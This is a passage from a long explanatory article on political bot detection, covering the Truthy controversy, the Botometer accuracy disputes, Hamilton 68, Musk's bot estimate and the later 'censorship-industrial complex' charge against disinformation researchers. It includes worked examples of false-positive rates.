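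The published examples look much less balanced. All four of the truthy memes illustrated in the 2011 paper helped Republicans or conservatives. They were the #ampat hashtag, @PeaceKaren_25, Boehner's website, and a smear against Chris Coons, the Democratic Senate candidate in Delaware. About ten bots spread stories against Coons in thousands of tweets, adding different hashtags to disguise the duplicates. The researchers traced most of those bots to the owner of the website the tweets linked to. The Free Beacon objected that the chapter contained no example of a suspended liberal account, and the 2011 paper has none either.

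Liberals used similar tactics in this period. Feamster and his colleagues at Georgia Tech collected nearly 100,000 tweets about a Nevada Senate race and the federal debt ceiling. They found users "on both sides of the partisan aisle" who tweeted in bursts and coordinated with seemingly unrelated accounts to post duplicates. Truthy's examples therefore don't give a full picture of online manipulation at the time. The most blatant campaigns in the autumn of 2010 may have come from the right, or the researchers may have noticed those more quickly. The 2011 paper does not settle this, because it does not report how many of the 61 truthy memes were conservative or give separate error rates for each side. The reviewers could also see which side a meme favoured, which could have biased their labels.

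Pai's evidence of a partisan motive was a phrase about "right-leaning users", which he found ominous. *Partisan Asymmetries in Online Political Activity* (Conover, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2012), the source of the phrase, compared 10,741 left-leaning users with 6,747 right-leaning ones around the 2010 election to see what had become of the Democrats' online advantage from 2008. The researchers found that the right-leaning users now posted over 50% more political content, had more mutual ties and formed a network better suited to spreading messages quickly. They presented these users as politically engaged and did not accuse them of deception.

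The same findings raise the possibility that Truthy mistook real conservatives for astroturf more often than it did real liberals, which Pai did not mention. Truthy treated repeated exchanges within a closed group of accounts as a sign of astroturf, and real conservatives may have formed tighter groups than real liberals in 2010. The published results do not test whether this led to more errors. The possibility is a better reason to suspect unequal treatment than anything in Smith's letter, and it doesn't require the researchers to have had a political motive.

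### What Truthy stored

Truthy did keep a database of political tweets. Of the 305 million tweets it processed in 2010, 1.2 million contained a political keyword. It stored the 600,000 whose memes had appeared about five times within an hour, or roughly one in 500 of all the tweets processed. The researchers also saved every tweet they collected, political or not, in daily files.

Menczer said "We don't have a database" in response to headlines about federal officials tracking hate speech. Physics Today quoted him as saying just before it, "We are not defining hate speech." He apparently meant that his group kept no register of people or hate speech for the government, and CNetS denied exactly that in its rebuttal. In the chapter, where the 600,000 tweets were "entered in our database", the word has its ordinary computing sense of a store of records. The two statements are compatible in context,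 but Menczer's sentence was untrue as he spoke it, and his critics had good reason to quote it.

Menczer and Flammini also said, in the interview that Good Authority hosts, that they did "not monitor individual people". That is true of most of their research, but McKelvey and Menczer (2012) explained in *Truthy* that visitors to the website could download its statistics about individual users, including their estimated partisanship. McKelvey and Menczer also mentioned a "large historical repository" and a plan to open up all the tweets collected since September 2010.

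All of these tweets were public, but people may still not want a university to publish a guess about their politics, and the guess can be wrong. Conover and colleagues' method for inferring political affiliation was 87% accurate, so it mislabelled about one user in eight.

### Standards for speech and the government's role

Smith also wrote that Truthy had "proposed to develop standards for online political speech". The closest thing to a standard in the 2011 paper is the instruction for labelling memes, which concerned how accounts behaved and did not bind anyone on Twitter. Visitors to the website could apply any standard they liked when using its "truthy" button, but they clicked it only 304 times, and the number of clicks a meme received mostly reflected its popularity.

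The researchers' wording made the charge more plausible than it should have been. They wrote about detecting "political misinformation" and "smear campaigns", which most readers would take to mean false or unfair statements, although Truthy did not check statements for truth or fairness.

Federal money supported Truthy from early on. The published examples predate the disputed grant, but Ratkiewicz and colleagues credited an earlier NSF grant, along with the Lilly Foundation and their university. For the later version of the site, McKelvey and Menczer credited the disputed grant, the McDonnell Foundation and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. The government did partly fund Truthy, as critics said. Smith did not produce any evidence that the government directed the project, such as an instruction from an official to study a particular party or a request from NSF to have an account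 removed.

### Pai's objection in principle

Pai's main argument was that the government should not be an arbiter of political truth. This still applies even if the researchers were fair, their method was accurate and their data was public. Officials have a stake in political debate because it can lead to them losing office. If they fund research that sorts political messages into honest and deceptive, they can influence which kinds of deception researchers look for, and on which side.

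A later administration could fund a version of Truthy with different keywords and labels, or press platforms to act on its results, and the original researchers could do little to stop it. A commentary in Forbes warned that politicians and regulators might use the findings to declare ideas they disliked "hate speech" or "subversive propaganda". People might also post more cautiously if they believed a federally funded project was rating them, even if they were never penalised.

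Babette Boliek, a law professor, put the argument in constitutional terms in *Government Sponsors Truthy Study of Twitter*. She thought that identifying types of content was subjective by definition, and that the First Amendment exists to keep speech free from "even the threat of government repercussion". She contrasted Truthy with an experiment in which Facebook altered users' news feeds to study their moods. That experiment angered users, but it raised no First Amendment question because Facebook is a private company. She proposed that Truthy find private funding.

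The Supreme Court has shown a similar distrust of official judgments about truth. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), it struck down a law against lying about military honours, and the lead opinion invoked the Ministry of Truth from Orwell's *1984*. But people who broke that law could go to prison, whereas an NSF grant does not penalise anyone.

The researchers replied that Truthy examined how messages spread and left the public to judge their merits. This is a good answer to the charge of policing opinions, because whether one person is posing as ten is a question of fact, whatever that person's party. The reply also fits Pai's ideal of robust public debate. As Ratkiewicz and colleagues pointed out, people are more likely to believe a message that seems to come from several independent sources, so invented supporters give an idea an unearned advantage.

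But the researchers chose to apply the method to elections, compiled the keywords and defined what counted as misleading. Volunteers who coordinate their posts openly can produce much the same pattern as hired astroturfers, so someone has to decide which coordination is deceptive. The way a classifier works also doesn't determine who should pay for it or what officials may do with its results.

Pai's principle is still hard to apply as broadly as he stated it. Since the 1970s, NSF has funded the American National Election Studies, which survey voters about their parties and opinions, and few people regard them as a threat to free speech. Unlike the Twitter users in Truthy's data, those voters agree to take part. The abuse Pai feared would come from officials acting on the research, so a ban on using it to get lawful speech removed would address the problem more directly than a ban on funding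 it. Someone who doubts that officials would obey such a rule still has reason to prefer the funding ban.

### How a neutral detector can produce unequal results

Smith treated the suspension of conservative accounts as a sign that Truthy had targeted conservatives. But a detector that ignores politics can still mark more accounts on one side if that side has more bots. Suppose two political groups have 1,000 accounts each, with 40 bots in group A and 10 in group B. A detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly marks 1% of humans in both groups would mark about 46 accounts in group A and 19 in group B.

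| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 40 | 10 |
| Humans | 960 | 990 |
| Bots correctly marked | 36 | 9 |
| Humans wrongly marked | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Total marked (rounded) | 46 | 19 |

Group A has more than twice as many marked accounts, although a human has the same 1% chance of being marked in either group. A platform that suspended every marked account would suspend more of group A, but about 21% of the accounts suspended there would be humans wrongly suspended, compared with 52% in group B.

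A biased detector could produce the same totals. If both groups had ten bots, and the detector wrongly marked 3.7% of the humans in group A but only 1% of those in group B, it would again mark about 46 and 19 accounts. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the totals alone whether a detector is fair. They would have to check its errors separately for each group, using accounts already known to be bots or humans.

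Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues examined a real disparity of this kind in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, published in Nature in October 2024. They checked which of 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 presidential election Twitter later suspended. Those who had shared #Trump2020 were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as those who had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020, according to Tech Policy Press' *New studies shed light on misinformation news consumption and content moderation*.

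The Trump supporters had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites. Because liberal fact-checkers might have marked down conservative sites, the researchers also used ratings from politically balanced groups and from Republicans alone. Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* reported that the difference remained. Similar patterns appeared in other data from 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. The researchers also estimated that the Trump supporters' accounts were more likely to be bots.

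MIT Sloan (2024) summarised the conclusion as "unequal sanctions are not evidence of biased policies". That is right, but unequal sanctions do not rule out bias either. Twitter did not publish its reason for each suspension, and a biased company, like a neutral one, would suspend more people from the group that broke its rules more often.

A later test, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), relied on X's own users instead of expert raters. X's Community Notes programme lets users write notes explaining why a post is misleading, and other users vote on whether each note is helpful. X accepts a note as helpful only if people who usually disagree with one another support it. The researchers examined 218,382 notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024 and inferred each poster's party mainly from the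 accounts the poster followed.

Republicans wrote 60% of the posts that attracted a proposed note and 70% of those with a note that X accepted, 2.3 times as many as Democrats. Group size did not explain the gap, because Democrats outnumbered Republicans in a random sample of posts. Renault and colleagues argued that a surplus of Democratic note-writers could not explain it either. If it did, they reasoned, the gap should have narrowed among accepted notes, which require agreement across political lines, but it widened. This makes rater bias a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out that Democrats wrote better notes, which would win support from both sides more often.

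These studies concern misinformation in the 2020s, so they cannot show who ran astroturf campaigns in 2010. Which side is sanctioned more also depends on the behaviour a rule penalises. Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, analysed how more than 13 million Twitter users shared messages from members of Congress between 2009 and 2019. A standard classifier rated the messages that liberals shared as relatively more toxic, so a platform that penalised toxicity without regard to party might well sanction more liberals.

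## How reliable is bot detection, and do its scientific critics support the political charge?

A bot detector can classify nearly all accounts correctly and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose 500 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 5% of the humans. It will flag 450 bots and 475 people. About 95% of its classifications are correct, yet about 51% of the 925 flagged accounts belong to people.

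This happens because people outnumber bots 19 to 1 in the example, so even a small error rate wrongly flags many of them. The human share of flagged accounts would be 24% if 15% of all accounts were bots, as Botometer assumes, and 85% if only 1% were bots.

Counting flagged accounts also exaggerates how common bots are. The detector in the example flags 9.25% of accounts when only 5% are bots. A researcher who knows both error rates can correct for this, as epidemiologists do with imperfect medical tests:

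$$\text{share of bots} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false positive rate}} = \frac{0.0925 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.05$$

But the error rates must be accurate for the accounts being studied. If the detector actually marked 8% of the humans among them as bots and the researcher assumed 5%, the corrected estimate would be 8.4%.

### The case against Botometer

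In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) measured this problem in Botometer, the tool social scientists used most. They collected its scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. Nearly half should have been easy to classify, because they belonged to members of the US Congress and the German parliament or were self-declared bots. Varol and colleagues had labelled the rest.

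Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots. At a threshold of 0.76, which Keller and Klinger had chosen for a study of the 2017 German election, 41% of the accounts Botometer flagged as bots were human, and it missed about 80% of the actual bots. When the human accounts were all German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts were human. Over the three months, the scores of 27% of the newly collected bots and 7% of the German politicians crossed the threshold at least once.

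Botometer's makers suggested that some of the politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged as bots and found one who automatically copied her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. The test has limits, since bots that announce themselves may not behave like bots that pretend to be people. It also used Botometer's third version, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledged that the fourth performed better overall. They still considered Botometer useful if researchers checked its results by hand.

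Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) were much harsher in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. They examined accounts that Botometer had flagged in real research settings. First they tried to repeat Keller and Klinger's study, which had estimated that 9.9% of German parties' Twitter followers were bots during the campaign. Using the same threshold in May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil got 51.8%. They inspected every 2,500th flagged account, 109 in all, and did not consider any of them a bot. More than a fifth had posted only one tweet, which was apparently enough to get a very high bot score.

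The second set came from Dunn and colleagues, who had studied tweets about vaccines and agreed to share their list of 197,971 supposed bots. Gallwitz and Kreil selected 132 of these accounts, of which 121 still existed. They found no sign of automation in 116, whose owners included a pediatrician in California and a public health officer in Uganda. The other five were harmless accounts, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs. At least two people were on the list because they had shared a tweet that sought a blood donor for a sick golden retriever and contained the word "vaccinations".

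Gallwitz and Kreil also cited two other teams that had checked Botometer's results by hand. One found that all 29 flagged accounts in a sample of 500 were human, and the other found that 67 of 68 were. Four separate samples therefore show the same pattern, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

From this evidence, Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that the whole field was "fundamentally flawed" and that they had yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot. These conclusions go too far. Finding no bots among 109 accounts is statistically compatible with about 2.7% of the flagged accounts being bots, which would be more than 7,000 of the 270,572 in their first test. The fox8 network, which Yang and Menczer described a year later, is a credible example of malicious bots. Dunn and colleagues' list was full of errors, but they had concluded that bots played only a limited role in spreading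 criticism of vaccines, so not every study with false positives exaggerated the threat.

Gallwitz and Kreil also argued on theoretical grounds that using Botometer to measure the share of bots is circular, because researchers who expect many bots can pick a low threshold and find many. The correction shown above can avoid this problem if researchers measure the error rates on a sample of their own accounts. In many published studies, researchers had not measured these rates, so the objection applies fully to those studies.

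Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, traced problems in bot detection to the labelled accounts that researchers use to train and test detectors. They examined 11 popular collections of these accounts and built decision trees that classified each account using at most four yes-or-no questions. The trees came within five percentage points of the best detector's accuracy on seven of the ten collections that had a published result for comparison.

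In one of the collections, for example, checking whether an account had used the word "earthquake" separated bots from humans with 98% accuracy. This worked because the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, whose researchers had contacted people tweeting about earthquakes. A detector trained on this collection could score very well without learning anything about bots.

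Hays and colleagues then trained a program on all but one of the collections and tested it on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. Six of the ten tests scored between 0.52 and 0.57. The three best results, between 0.77 and 0.84, involved collections that shared accounts or methods with the training data. The tests used only four basic figures, such as the number of followers, while Botometer uses more than 1,000 features. The results are therefore strong evidence against the collections, but they don't directly measure Botometer's accuracy.

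### How the bot researchers replied

Botometer's makers had already conceded many of the tool's limits. In *Botometer 101* (2022), Yang, Ferrara and Menczer reported an AUC of 0.99 on the tool's own labelled accounts, but warned that it may be less accurate on accounts unlike those. They advised researchers to label a sample of their own accounts by hand and use it to choose a threshold, or at least to repeat the analysis at several thresholds.

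They showed how much the threshold matters by comparing 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies with 2,000 about Apple's shares. At a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets. At 0.7 the result was reversed, and both differences were statistically significant. They explained that the cryptocurrency discussions had many accounts with middling scores, while the Apple discussion had more with very high scores. This is why they prefer to compare whole distributions of scores. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against that too, because in their data the distributions looked different even when the share of bots was the same.

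The guide also recommends using Botometer's calibrated probability to choose a threshold. In its example, 10% of the accounts above a certain score are human, which the guide calls "a false positive rate of 10%". That figure is usually called the false discovery rate, while the false positive rate is the share of all humans that the detector wrongly flags. In the example at the start of this section, the false positive rate is 5% and the false discovery rate is 51%, so a reader who confuses them could badly misjudge a detector.

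Menczer and Yang later joined other bot researchers in a longer reply, *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023, last revised March 2025). It accused Gallwitz and Kreil of changing their criteria from case to case. Botometer counts any partly automated account as a bot, whereas Gallwitz and Kreil had treated accounts that automatically posted news headlines, or copied posts from other apps, as human. They had also used a different version of the tool from Keller and Klinger's, so they could not use their figure of 51.8% to show that the original 9.9% was wrong.

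Those are fair points about the German study, but they do little to defend the vaccine list, where 116 of 121 accounts showed no automation. Cresci and colleagues also objected that Gallwitz and Kreil had inspected only 0.04% of the flagged German accounts. This argument is weak, because a survey's precision depends much more on sample size than on the fraction of the population sampled.

Cresci and colleagues argued against Hays and colleagues that no collection of bots can be perfectly representative, because bots come in networks, each with its own quirks, and many networks remain hidden. They also pointed out that Hays and colleagues had tested only programs trained on labelled examples. Other methods need no labels and look for groups of accounts that behave suspiciously alike. But Cresci and colleagues were wrong to suggest that Hays and colleagues considered bot detection a solved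 problem. Hays and colleagues had described that as an outsider's impression and set out to refute it.

Despite the tone of their dispute, the two sides agree that bot detectors have flaws, but they disagree over whether the detectors are still worth using. Cresci and colleagues wrote that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem" and that scientists have no consensus on how much bots contribute to disinformation. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on one collection of accounts, tested them on others, and found that accuracy often dropped sharply.

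### Accuracy in 2026

The measured accuracy of bot detection depends heavily on the test, so recent evaluations have not produced a single figure. Trokhymovych and colleagues had far more success classifying whole accounts than single messages. They also noted that OpenAI had withdrawn its program for recognising machine-written text because it was unreliable. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that benchmarks often inflate performance by comparing bots with randomly chosen users, and recommends comparing them with real people who post just as often. It also warns that a detector retrained on its own mistakes could suppress legitimate minority voices.

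Human judgment is not a dependable substitute. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day experiment on a social network built for research. The experiment included 225 recruited participants and 80 bots that had learned by trial and error to win people over while avoiding a detector. Each day, the participants reported accounts they suspected were bots.

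La Gatta and colleagues scored the reports with the F1 measure, which combines the share of bots found with the share of accusations that were correct. A perfect score is 1. Men scored 0.45 and women 0.44, while native English speakers scored 0.52 and others 0.15. Combining people's reports with the output of AI detectors worked better than either alone. Only 86 recruits took an active part, so the differences between groups are uncertain. But the low scores fit earlier studies, in which typically fewer than half of the accounts people called bots were bots.

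In October 2026, the Indiana group released Botometer Blue, a version for the social network Bluesky. It gives each account a bot score, based on its profile, and a "slop score", which measures how closely its recent posts resemble AI-generated bot content. The Observatory on Social Media's *New OSoMe tools* (2026) presents both as signals of automation, not as "a definitive classification". It is sensible to read any bot score this way, and the claim is much more modest than the headlines about armies of bots in the late 2010s.

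### Hamilton 68

Many of those headlines relied on Hamilton 68, a website that did not use bot scores. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund think tank, launched it in August 2017. The site followed about 600 Twitter accounts that its makers linked to Russian influence efforts and displayed the hashtags, topics and links popular among them.

The makers kept the list of accounts secret but described how they had chosen them. Some accounts had helped spread stories that Russian state media promoted, some belonged to open supporters of the Russian government, and some appeared to use automation to amplify the others. They also said the list included people who might not know they were part of a pro-Russian network. They were less careful in the site's banner, where they promised to track "Russian influence operations on Twitter".

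Journalists and politicians often left out the qualifications. In January 2018, Republicans were using the hashtag #ReleaseTheMemo to demand that a congressional memo criticising the FBI be published. Two leading Democrats, Dianne Feinstein and Adam Schiff, cited the dashboard when they asked Twitter and Facebook to investigate Russian involvement in the campaign. A month later, after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, the New York Times used the dashboard's data for a story about a Russian "bot" army. Clint Watts, one of the dashboard's creators, told BuzzFeed News that month that he was "not convinced on this bot thing".

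Twitter's staff had meanwhile used the dashboard's requests for data to work out which accounts were on the list. Yoel Roth, who later became the company's head of trust and safety, wrote to colleagues that the dashboard "falsely accuses a bunch of legitimate right-leaning accounts of being Russian bots". He wanted Twitter to say so publicly, but others were wary of a public fight with the Alliance, and the company gave only private warnings.

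The journalist Matt Taibbi published the emails on 27 January 2023 as part of the Twitter Files, a series of stories based on internal documents that Elon Musk had shared with selected writers after buying the company. Taibbi called the dashboard a fraud and alleged that its makers had presented the ordinary conversations of mostly real, mostly American users as Russian scheming. He said only 36 of the 644 accounts on the list had been registered in Russia. One of the others belonged to Joe Lauria, the editor of the news site Consortium News.

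The Alliance answered that it had never claimed all the accounts were bots or under Russian control. It said it had explained this from the start and had tried to correct reporters who got it wrong. It had already retired the dashboard in 2018, and its successor, Hamilton 2.0, follows accounts openly connected to foreign governments.

The makers' published method contains the qualifications they mention, so the charge of outright fraud is hard to sustain. But they had built a tool for journalists, and because the list was secret, nobody outside Twitter could check it. People on the list could not defend themselves because they did not know they were on it. Twitter had an interest in playing down Russian activity on its platform, but its staff could also see registration data that outsiders could not, so their verdict is hard to dismiss. The same emails are evidence against the charge of censorship,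 because Twitter's staff rejected the list and the published messages don't show them suspending anyone for being on it.

### Musk's count of bots

Musk himself had relied on Botometer a few months before he bought Twitter. Twitter estimated that fewer than 5% of its accounts were false or spam. After the company accepted his offer in April 2022, Musk disputed this figure, put the deal on hold and demanded more proof, as Fast Company Middle East's *Computer scientists explain why Musk’s obsession with Twitter bots misses the point* recounts. He then tried to withdraw, and Twitter sued him. In response to the lawsuit, his team used Botometer to estimate that 33% of "visible accounts" were false or spam.

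Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour* covered the reaction of Kai-Cheng Yang, who maintained Botometer. He told the BBC that the figure "doesn't mean anything", because the result depends on the threshold for calling an account a bot. Twitter's lawyers pointed out that Botometer had earlier rated Musk's own account as probably a bot.

The two estimates measured different things. Nieman Lab (2022) explained that fake accounts impersonate people and spam accounts send unwanted promotions in bulk, and that neither has to be a bot. Twitter's 5% also referred only to daily users who could be shown advertisements. Musk completed the purchase in October 2022 without a trial, so no court ruled on either number.

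Musk later became a close political ally of Donald Trump, and his Twitter Files supplied much of the material for the new attack on disinformation research. His use of Botometer shows that anyone can use a high bot count for their own purposes. Researchers had reason to object to his number, but some of the studies Gallwitz and Kreil criticised had used much the same method.

### Seeing bots everywhere

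People who have never used a detector make similar mistakes. In an Indiana University experiment published in 2023, participants overestimated how common bots were and believed that other people were more easily influenced by bots than they were. Encountering bots during the experiment strengthened both beliefs and increased support for stricter regulation. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site Texty (2026), participants also tended to overrate their ability to recognise bots.

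Texty returned to the study in October 2026 because of an unconfirmed story that Ukrainian strikes on data centres had silenced Russia's bots. Renée DiResta, formerly research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the site that such stories support a comforting belief that one's political opponents are not real. The word "bot" makes this belief easy to hold because it has no agreed meaning and lets people dismiss an argument without answering it.

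*Botometer 101* describes users calling people they disagreed with bots and citing their Botometer scores as proof. *You are a Bot!* (2023), a large study of such accusations on Twitter since 2007, found that users mostly made them to deny that the other person was human. It warns researchers not to treat accusations as evidence when they train detectors. The same bias can affect the people who label accounts for research. Hays and colleagues cited experiments in which people were more likely to take an account for a bot if they disagreed with its opinions. If most labellers in a project share a political outlook, the detector could learn their bias without anyone intending it.

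### From wrong labels to censorship

The scientific critics do support part of the political case. Researchers published inflated counts of bots, journalists repeated them, and many of the "bots" were real people expressing their own opinions. A conservative who learned that a think tank had secretly listed his account as linked to Russia had good reason to be angry. Inflated counts can also influence policy. Gallwitz and Kreil linked the alarm about bots to a 2019 California law and a 2020 German media treaty, both of which require some automated accounts to be identified as automated.

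The charge of censorship requires more than that. Someone has to remove the speech, and for the First Amendment to apply, the government has to be responsible. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, Gallwitz and Kreil, and Hays and colleagues did not claim that either had happened. The most serious accusation about motive is Gallwitz and Kreil's "impression" that most of the researchers they contacted knew that many or all of their supposed bots were human. They offered no evidence for it, and even if it were true, the researchers would be guilty of scientific misconduct, not censorship.

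People can still lose their accounts because of detection errors. Cresci and colleagues list cases in which platforms removed accounts that researchers had identified, and count these removals among the field's successes. None of these works shows how many of those accounts were wrongly labelled. The people in charge at Twitter, at least, were sceptical of outside detectors. Roth, whom Republicans later accused of censoring conservatives, had privately defended conservative users against Hamilton 68. In 2020, he and a colleague publicly criticised how outsiders identified bots.

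The errors do not appear to target one party either. Botometer flagged people for being inactive, for writing in German or for having posted only once. It rated 47% of members of Congress on Twitter as bots in April 2018, but 0.4% a year later. Gallwitz and Kreil suspected that its makers had added the members to the training data in the meantime. But neither they nor the other critics published error rates by party, so a partisan bias remains possible.

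Finding such a bias would require researchers to publish their labels and mistakes, and political attacks give them a reason not to. Gallwitz and Kreil found most authors extremely reluctant to share their lists of bots, and only Dunn and colleagues gave them the data they needed. Privacy and Twitter's rules may explain some of this. But researchers who have seen a congressional committee quote a book chapter as evidence of wrongdoing may also hesitate to publish a list of a thousand people mislabeled as bots by a federally funded program. Botometer's makers complained in 2022 that some critics "exploit these limitations to undermine the entire field". If scientists come to see every critic that way, they will be slower to accept valid corrections.

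## How did the censorship charge return after 2022, and how has it fared in court?

After 2022, the censorship charge once made against Truthy returned on a much larger scale. Critics accused federal agencies, universities, charities and technology companies of jointly suppressing conservative speech, and called the alleged network the "censorship-industrial complex". Most of the disputed posts concerned the 2020 election or Covid-19, and many came from real people writing under their own names.

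Research on bots and influence operations became part of this dispute because of how platforms responded to the 2016 election. Russian operatives had posed as Americans online, and platforms expanded their moderation to catch fake accounts run from abroad. The communications scholar Dannagal Young told Type Investigations, a nonprofit newsroom, that the Russians' posts were not very different from what real Americans were saying. During the pandemic, platforms also removed claims about the virus and vaccines that they judged false, sometimes with encouragement from federal officials. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, they suspended President Trump. Many conservatives saw the search for fake accounts and the removal of real people's opinions as a single campaign.

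### The Stanford Internet Observatory

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, founded the Stanford Internet Observatory in June 2019 to study how people misuse the internet. The observatory became the critics' main academic target, although much of its work did not concern Americans' opinions.

DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that the group published more than 70 analyses of covert campaigns and platform takedowns between 2019 and 2024. She was involved in the events she describes, having lost her job as the group's research manager in the dispute. In a typical case, a platform removed a network of accounts and gave the researchers the accounts' posts. The researchers worked out whom the accounts had impersonated, how the accounts had coordinated and whether anyone had paid attention. They could not see the platform's login records, but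 they could follow the network onto other sites. Their findings did not always support the platform's view of who was behind the network.

In 2022, for example, Meta gave the Stanford Internet Observatory data on part of a network of 259 Facebook profiles and 107 Instagram accounts that it had traced to an Israeli public relations firm. The Observatory noted that Meta had removed the network for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, not for the content of its posts. The group studied America's adversaries, but it also examined five years of covert pro-Western campaigns in *Unheard Voice* (2022), and DiResta recalls investigating operations run by contractors linked to the Pentagon.

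Many of these campaigns failed. Before the 2022 midterm elections, Twitter removed six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran. The networks had posted 705,864 tweets, and 84% of them received no likes.

Platforms made the decisions in these cases, but the researchers sometimes prompted those decisions. In March 2020 Twitter disclosed that it had removed 5,350 accounts linked to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that its tip had led to the takedown.

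### How the Election Integrity Partnership handled a post

In 2020 the group also began reporting posts to platforms during an election campaign. It formed the Election Integrity Partnership with the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the analysis company Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.

*The Long Fuse* (2021), the Election Integrity Partnership's final report, traces the idea for the partnership to four Stanford students interning at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps to protect election systems. No federal agency had the job of correcting false claims about voting, so local election officials had nowhere to send them. The Observatory consulted CISA, and the partnership began on 26 July 2020, 100 days before the election.

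The partners covered false or misleading claims about how to vote, attempts to scare people away from voting, encouragement of fraud, and unfounded claims that the results were illegitimate. They excluded general attacks on candidates. About 120 analysts, many of them students, worked in four-hour shifts and handled each case as follows:

1. An analyst who noticed a suspicious claim opened a ticket, which was a case file in the project-management program Jira. Outside organisations could also send tips. The partnership's own staff created 79% of the tickets. Another 16% came from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that mostly passed on reports from state and local election officials.
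2. A junior analyst checked whether the claim was within the project's scope, archived the posts and looked for a fact-check by election officials or news organisations.
3. A senior analyst traced the claim's origin and spread, and looked for signs of coordination or foreign involvement.
4. A manager decided whether to keep watching, publish something about the claim, ask an election official about it or share the ticket with a platform. The partnership's policy was to alert platforms only to posts that seemed to break their own published rules.
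5. The platform's staff reviewed the posts and decided whether to act. An analyst followed the ticket until they had answered.

In one case from October 2020, a civic group reported a well-meant Facebook post with advice about marks on ballots. The advice did not apply everywhere, and people were copying it word for word. A senior analyst alerted Facebook and Twitter, and a manager told the Center for Internet Security so that election officials would know.

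The partnership processed 639 tickets within its scope between 3 September and 19 November 2020, including 142 on election day. It shared 363 of them with at least one outside organisation. Twitter received 220, Facebook 158, Google 46 and TikTok 40. Some tickets went to several companies.

On 7 December the researchers ran a program that visited all 4,832 links in the tickets they had shared with platforms. It found no visible action on 65% of the links. Platforms had put labels on 21% and a warning screen in front of 1%, and the remaining 13%, or about 630 links, no longer worked. These figures are approximate because the program could not determine whether a platform or the author had deleted a post, or whether a platform had quietly shown a post to fewer people.

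DiResta (2026), in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, wrote that the posts taken down were almost entirely threats of violence, phishing and fake official accounts. The project's own data do not support a statement that strong. Phishing and fake official accounts had high removal rates, but about half of the links with unfounded claims about rejected ballots had also disappeared. TikTok removed 64% of the links reported to it.

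### How the idea of a "censorship-industrial complex" spread

In April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board, to be led by the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz. Officials explained its purpose so poorly that opponents could easily present it as a ministry of truth. Jankowicz received death threats and resigned after three weeks, and the board never met.

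The same month, Mike Benz launched the Foundation for Freedom Online, a small organisation that published reports on alleged censorship. Benz had been a speechwriter in the first Trump administration and spent its last few months at the State Department. He treated a wide range of activities as hidden censorship, including media literacy programmes and nonprofit journalism.

Benz also claimed that the Election Integrity Partnership had got 22 million tweets censored. The figure came from the researchers' own post-election count of tweets related to the rumours they had studied. *Background on the SIO's Projects on Social Media*, a fact sheet from the Stanford Internet Observatory, puts the number of tweets that the partnership had identified as possible violations at 2,890. Even if Twitter had removed all of them, Benz's figure would be about 7,600 times too high.

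The theory reached a wider public through the Twitter Files. Taibbi and another writer, Michael Shellenberger, used Twitter's internal emails to argue that the company had worked with the government and researchers to silence people. In a 2023 podcast, Shellenberger credited Benz with showing him that the problem went beyond Twitter to the government. Stanford pointed out that the emails also showed Twitter's staff checking reports against the company's rules and declining to act on some.

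In February 2023 Margot Cleveland popularised the phrase "censorship-industrial complex" with an article in The Federalist, a conservative magazine. On 9 March Taibbi and Shellenberger testified before a House subcommittee led by the Ohio Republican Jim Jordan. Shellenberger submitted 68 pages describing a network of agencies and contractors that allegedly kept blacklists of people to censor.

Type Investigations traced the idea's growth in a study with MIT Technology Review, published in August 2026. Its reporters found nearly 30,000 tweets about the "censorship industry" or "censorship-industrial complex" between September 2011 and March 2026, and the number clearly peaked in the month of the hearing. Cleveland's article had been shared by 168 accounts, a record for the topic at the time. Shellenberger's post of his testimony received more than 2.7 million views, and a tweet sharing Taibbi's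 received 40 million.

A small group produced much of this material. Of the 13,475 accounts that posted or reposted about the idea, 71% did so only once. Benz used one of the two phrases more than 440 times after December 2022, more than anyone else the reporters examined.

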